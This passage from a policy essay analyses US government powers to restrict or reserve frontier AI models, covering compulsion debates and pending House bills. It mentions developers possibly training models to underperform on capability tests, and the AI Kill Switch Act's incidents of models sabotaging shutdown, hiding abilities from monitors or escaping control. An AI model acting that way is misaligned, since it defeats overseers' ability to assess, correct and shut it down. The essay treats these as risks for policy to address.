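Whether a delay helps depends on who can use the model during it. Suppose a model finds 3,000 serious flaws, and engineers working with government agencies can fix 100 a week. After 13 weeks, or about 90 days, 1,700 flaws remain. If outside engineers with access to the model can fix another 150 a week, the two groups finish in 12 weeks. (These numbers are invented, and real repairs take longer because customers have to install them.) Keeping outside engineers from using the model could slow the repairs that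 the delay is meant to allow time for.

Access for foreign engineers also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* gives the example of Japan, where American bases depend on local power, water and communications. Those bases stay exposed if Japanese utilities have to wait for the model.

The third assumption, about attackers, was central to the June dispute. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the experts' open letter called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The experts said Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. A few months could still be enough time to fix the worst flaws, so this objection is stronger against a long restriction than a short one.

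According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said only Anthropic's Mythos models could turn sample attack code into fully autonomous attacks. He also said Fable could not search the whole core of the Linux operating system for flaws. This difference supports restricting Mythos, which Anthropic was already doing, much more than withdrawing Fable from the public.

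Officials answered that they could not rely on Anthropic to act. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who said that the company's response to the reported weaknesses had damaged the government's trust. That complaint may be fair about one afternoon in June, but it is weak as a general claim about the leading developers, since Anthropic had limited Mythos to vetted organisations and OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra to strengthen its safeguards. But a law also has to work for careless developers, who might release a dangerous model without warning.

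### A supplier's veto over defence

The Pentagon argues against private vetoes on the principle that elected officials, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. It concludes that compulsion is justified because a supplier's usage policy takes some of those decisions away from officials and the military cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

Few people dispute that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei himself wrote this in February. He disagreed about whether a company's declining to sell its product for two uses is such a decision.

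A developer's refusal can block the government only if no other developer will sell to it. In February, Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, so the Pentagon had reason for concern. By May, eight companies had agreed to run their AI on classified networks for any lawful operational use. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude had come partly from its own buying choices, and it ended without an order under the Defense Production Act. The argument for compulsion would be much stronger if one developer were a year ahead of the others, or if all of them adopted the same restriction.

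The September ruling reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) does not fill this gap. It let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it distrusted, which is an alternative to compelling the supplier and usually a less drastic one.

The democratic principle that elected representatives should decide policy can also count against officials. Congress can vote on whether the military may use purchased data to profile Americans. A defence secretary who settles that question by threatening a supplier avoids a vote in Congress as well as the company's veto.

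### A rival with its own firms' models

In his argument about China, Aschenbrenner assumes that the Chinese government can use the best models Chinese companies build, that these models may determine who wins a conflict, and that the US government will fall behind unless it has the same power over American companies.

China's laws give officials broad powers to make demands of companies, although no order to an AI developer is publicly known. The signatories of the June letter thought it likely that China's government had private AI capabilities beyond those made public. They gave no public evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable for any major power.

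Competition with China does not show that the United States needs to compel its own developers. American agencies can already buy models better than China's. If they run short of computing capacity in a crisis, a priority order would help, and the government already has the power to issue one. Exclusive access would deny a model to American companies without letting the agencies do anything more with it. The American lead over China is about seven months, so reserving a model for the government for 90 days would take away more than 40 per cent of the time in which American businesses have a better model than their Chinese competitors.

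Aschenbrenner was more worried about theft. He doubted that private laboratories could stop a determined intelligence service, and a Chinese spy who copied the weights would get the model without paying to train it. This is a good reason for the state to help protect the weights, or even to require better security, but not for it to become the model's only user, because ordinary customers never hold the weights.

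A government project might also provoke the rival it is meant to deter. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would probably not accept the United States building a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. Their forecast is as speculative as Aschenbrenner's, but it shows that his conclusion does not follow from the threat alone.

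### What an order might damage

Some of the harm that critics predicted happened in June. Outside defenders lost access to Fable 5, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Axios reported that Katie Moussouris, the security researcher who had read Amazon's report, thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. Other experts feared that developers would remove useful security features from future models to avoid the same treatment, but nobody has shown that a developer did so.

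The engineer who writes as jhallard gives the most detailed account of how compulsion might damage an AI company from inside. In an invented scenario, the government makes Anthropic retrain a model. Anthropic delivers it, but the job takes twice as long as usual because staff stop working late and document every decision to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. The company reorganises, investors begin to price in political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing capacity it ordered years ahead. The government then rescues it in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

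Parts of this scenario have precedents. Senior staff who left OpenAI over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic. But political pressure evidently did not ruin Anthropic quickly, since it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than four months after Hegseth's ultimatum, while the government was still blacklisting it. This is only a partial test of the scenario, because Anthropic was resisting the government's demands, which may have raised morale, and no order made its engineers do work they opposed.

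The scenario depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have learned by practice and not written down. A government that seizes the weights can run the model but may not be able to train the next one. According to jhallard, success at the frontier depends on judgement, luck and a few researchers who know why earlier training runs failed. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up with the top American laboratories. A rival company can easily use new chips, but a training method designed around one laboratory's software and model architecture may be hard to transfer.

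The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear bomb designers and argued in 1995 that documents alone could not replace the designers' experience. Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies and still took four years after the first American test to explode a bomb, though a shortage of uranium also slowed them.

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American frontier without taking over any American laboratory's staff, so the necessary skill must be spreading or arising independently. A government with good engineers might also catch up, but it probably could not seize a leading laboratory and keep that laboratory's lead.

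The protection may not last either, because laboratories are trying to automate their own research, as jhallard concedes. A company is hard to coerce while it depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers who can leave. If it comes to depend on 15 executives and a largely automated research process, the government can pressure those executives as it has long pressured executives at defence contractors. On this view, a government would do better to wait until then before trying to coerce the company.

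Developers might also hide what their models can do. A company that expects to lose control of any model above a secret threshold has a reason to test less thoroughly, train the model to do badly on the tests, or keep it for internal use. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has done this to avoid the American framework. But the incentive grows with the severity of the government's response, and a 90-day reservation would cost a developer far more than a 30-day review.

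### Control short of ownership

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalisation" for government control over AI laboratories that remain privately owned. They thought the US government could meet most of its security aims through a mix of such controls, at much lower cost than taking the companies over.

The mildest controls mainly use money. The government can guarantee a loan, pay in advance for computing or protect a company from lawsuits, and ask for security clearances and audits in return. jhallard expects this to be quick but not very powerful, because the best laboratories are short of talent and time more than money. Officials can also steer chips, electricity and building permits towards cooperative companies, but that takes longer, and the favoured laboratory still has to know how to use what it receives.

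Control over a company's decisions is more intrusive. In 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions without owning the business. A similar share in an AI developer could let him veto a release or a change of headquarters, but it would not make researchers work harder or stay at the company.

Officials can also pressure staff. They could speed up visas for foreign researchers at a cooperative laboratory and delay them for researchers at its rival, or require clearances that only some employees can get. Of all these methods, jhallard suspects that threatening researchers' visas might do the most damage to the industry. It would also be hard to challenge, since each visa decision could look routine.

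A government that rewards compliance may also get worse models. It can see a laboratory's benchmark scores and willingness to sign contracts much more easily than it can predict which team will lead in six months. As jhallard points out, defence contractors often win work for reasons other than quality, such as the location of their factories. Strong commercial demand would limit the problem, because businesses would keep paying for whichever model worked best, but exclusive government access would remove that check.

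Aschenbrenner's proposal went further and would have brought the leading companies into one government-led effort, perhaps by agreement. Supporters of a single project argue that American laboratories would stop racing each other and could spend more time on safety, and that there would be fewer copies of the weights to protect. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought a single project could calm or intensify the race with China, and that its effect on security was unclear. The deciding factor for them was the danger of concentrating power, which also motivated Davidson's later work on coups.

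They have the better argument, mainly because a government can get the benefits of a single project without merging the laboratories. It can set the same security rules for several laboratories and restrict all of them if a race becomes too dangerous. Once it has merged them, it can't easily restore competition or find another supplier if the merged project fails.

### The bills in Congress

Two House bills would give officials explicit power to restrict dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A third bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would narrow the government's existing power to make companies fill its orders first. None had become law by early December 2026, and all three will expire if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in January.

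| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | DPA Modernization Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | President and the departments he delegates to |
| What they could order | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Cut off some or all users, or shut the model down | Serve the government first |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a serious incident | Declared emergency or disaster, or a public health emergency |
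| For how long | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit | Power expires in September 2031 |
| Disclosure | Congress within three days; final orders published with redactions | Report to Congress, with no deadline; developer tells users | Emergency declared publicly; orders can stay private |
| Court review | District court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | As now |
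| Compensation | No provision | No provision | Usual price |
| Last known step | Referred to House committees, July | Introduced, July | Approved by House committee, April |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), carry out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", so a developer in Anthropic's position could argue that a rival's public model already offers the same help.

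Under Section 8, the Commerce Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order and share all the information behind it.

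A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed. Wilful violators could face 10 years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day.

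These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June, but they have gaps. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if Commerce has already published methods for making one, so the department could skip this step by publishing nothing. Courts also could not ordinarily review a provisional order until a final one follows. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June export controls did, could end without a judge examining the evidence, although Commerce could not issue a second one on the same facts.

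The bill has an exception for claims that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether the exception covers a company's claim that officials issued a particular order to punish its speech, which is the claim an unpopular developer would most need to bring quickly.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export law for that reason, the developer could sue to block them. The clause covers some informal pressure because it applies to any action whose "purpose or effect" is to limit a release. But it also depends on the officials' reason, so if they said they were protecting trade secrets or enforcing ordinary export rules, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

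Obernolte's bill went to two House committees on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) targets models that act against their developers' or operators' intentions. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut those systems down.

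The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use that ability only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Such incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover quite minor misbehaviour. The response must be proportionate to the incident, which would probably protect a company from a total shutdown over a small error if a court ruled in time.

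The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could then challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision, and Anthropic waited 200 days for that court's ruling on its blacklisting. Because the orders have no end date, a temporary shutdown could last for months. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day.

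The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Lieu introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, also conflicts with Trump's June instruction that no company should be able to disable the military's AI systems. A developer can't easily keep a shutdown switch for every copy of its model and also give up control of the military's copies. Congress would need to specify who can shut down a model on a classified network.

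The annual defence authorisation bill is the most likely of these proposals to become law, but its known provisions on suppliers have little to do with compelled access. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) compared the House and Senate versions in July. Both would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, as part of a plan to let it repair its own equipment. Such rights normally let the government use a supplier's technical data and share it with other contractors for government work. Officials might try to use these rights to claim a developer's technical data, but retraining a model to stop refusing requests would be hard to describe as repair.

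The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still moving through Congress on 8 December, the date on its text. The bill's research provisions include a pilot programme on data security tools for AI systems. The programme would not let officials reserve a model, nor would it limit how long a reservation could last or compensate the developer.

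**Testing before release.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the proposal, which would replace the voluntary framework with a legal duty. It would give officials early access for testing rather than for use in their own operations.

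The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict models, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Neither House bill includes a special override. Congress would have to design one carefully, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that lawmakers cannot cancel an executive decision without sending the president a bill he can veto. It would be simpler for orders to end after a fixed period unless Congress votes to continue them.

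### Ninety days and a secret threat

Suppose a president announces on 1 March that only federal agencies may use a company's new model until 30 May, citing a threat he won't describe. Each bill's requirements would depend first on whether the threat comes from the model itself or from an enemy that agencies want to use the model against.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who thought hackers could use a frontier model to cause a disaster would have to act through the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, which would have to give the developer its preliminary basis and describe the dangerous circumstances with "reasonable particularity". Congressional committees would get a copy within three days, with a classified annex if necessary, so they would learn of the threat even if it were kept secret from the public.

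If the developer asked for a hearing on 11 March, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would end by 15 April. To keep the restriction until 30 May, the Secretary would need to issue a final order before the provisional one ended and publish it, though with redactions for national security. The developer ordinarily couldn't go to court until then. It would have lost up to 45 days of sales, and the bill provides no payment for those lost sales.

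The bill requires the Secretary to share everything the order is based on at the hearing, but the government would probably resist showing the company classified evidence. A workable compromise would be to let lawyers with security clearances see that evidence, though the bill does not specify this.

The Secretary could make the government the only user, because an order may restrict access for particular "categories of persons". The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Agencies could therefore use the model for their own operations while everyone else waited, and Section 8 would not limit them to repairing software. But the Secretary could not make the developer give agencies access. A developer that switched the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, would comply with an order that only banned other users.

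Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to find that a covered incident had already happened, report to Congress and choose a proportionate response. A secret threat would not be enough. After a covered incident, the order could last for 90 days or much longer. The company could petition the D.C. Circuit until 30 April, but might not get a ruling before 30 May. If there had been no incident, the president could use another law, because the bill does not make its own procedure the only one.

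If the president wants the model to counter a foreign enemy, neither bill would govern his order, and he would use the Defense Production Act instead. Under the DPA Modernization Act, he would first have to declare an emergency, which he could do without publishing the evidence for it. The declaration would let agencies get priority access at the usual price, but other customers could use whatever capacity remained. To exclude those customers, he would still need the allocation power and a finding that the model was scarce, which would be hard to justify.
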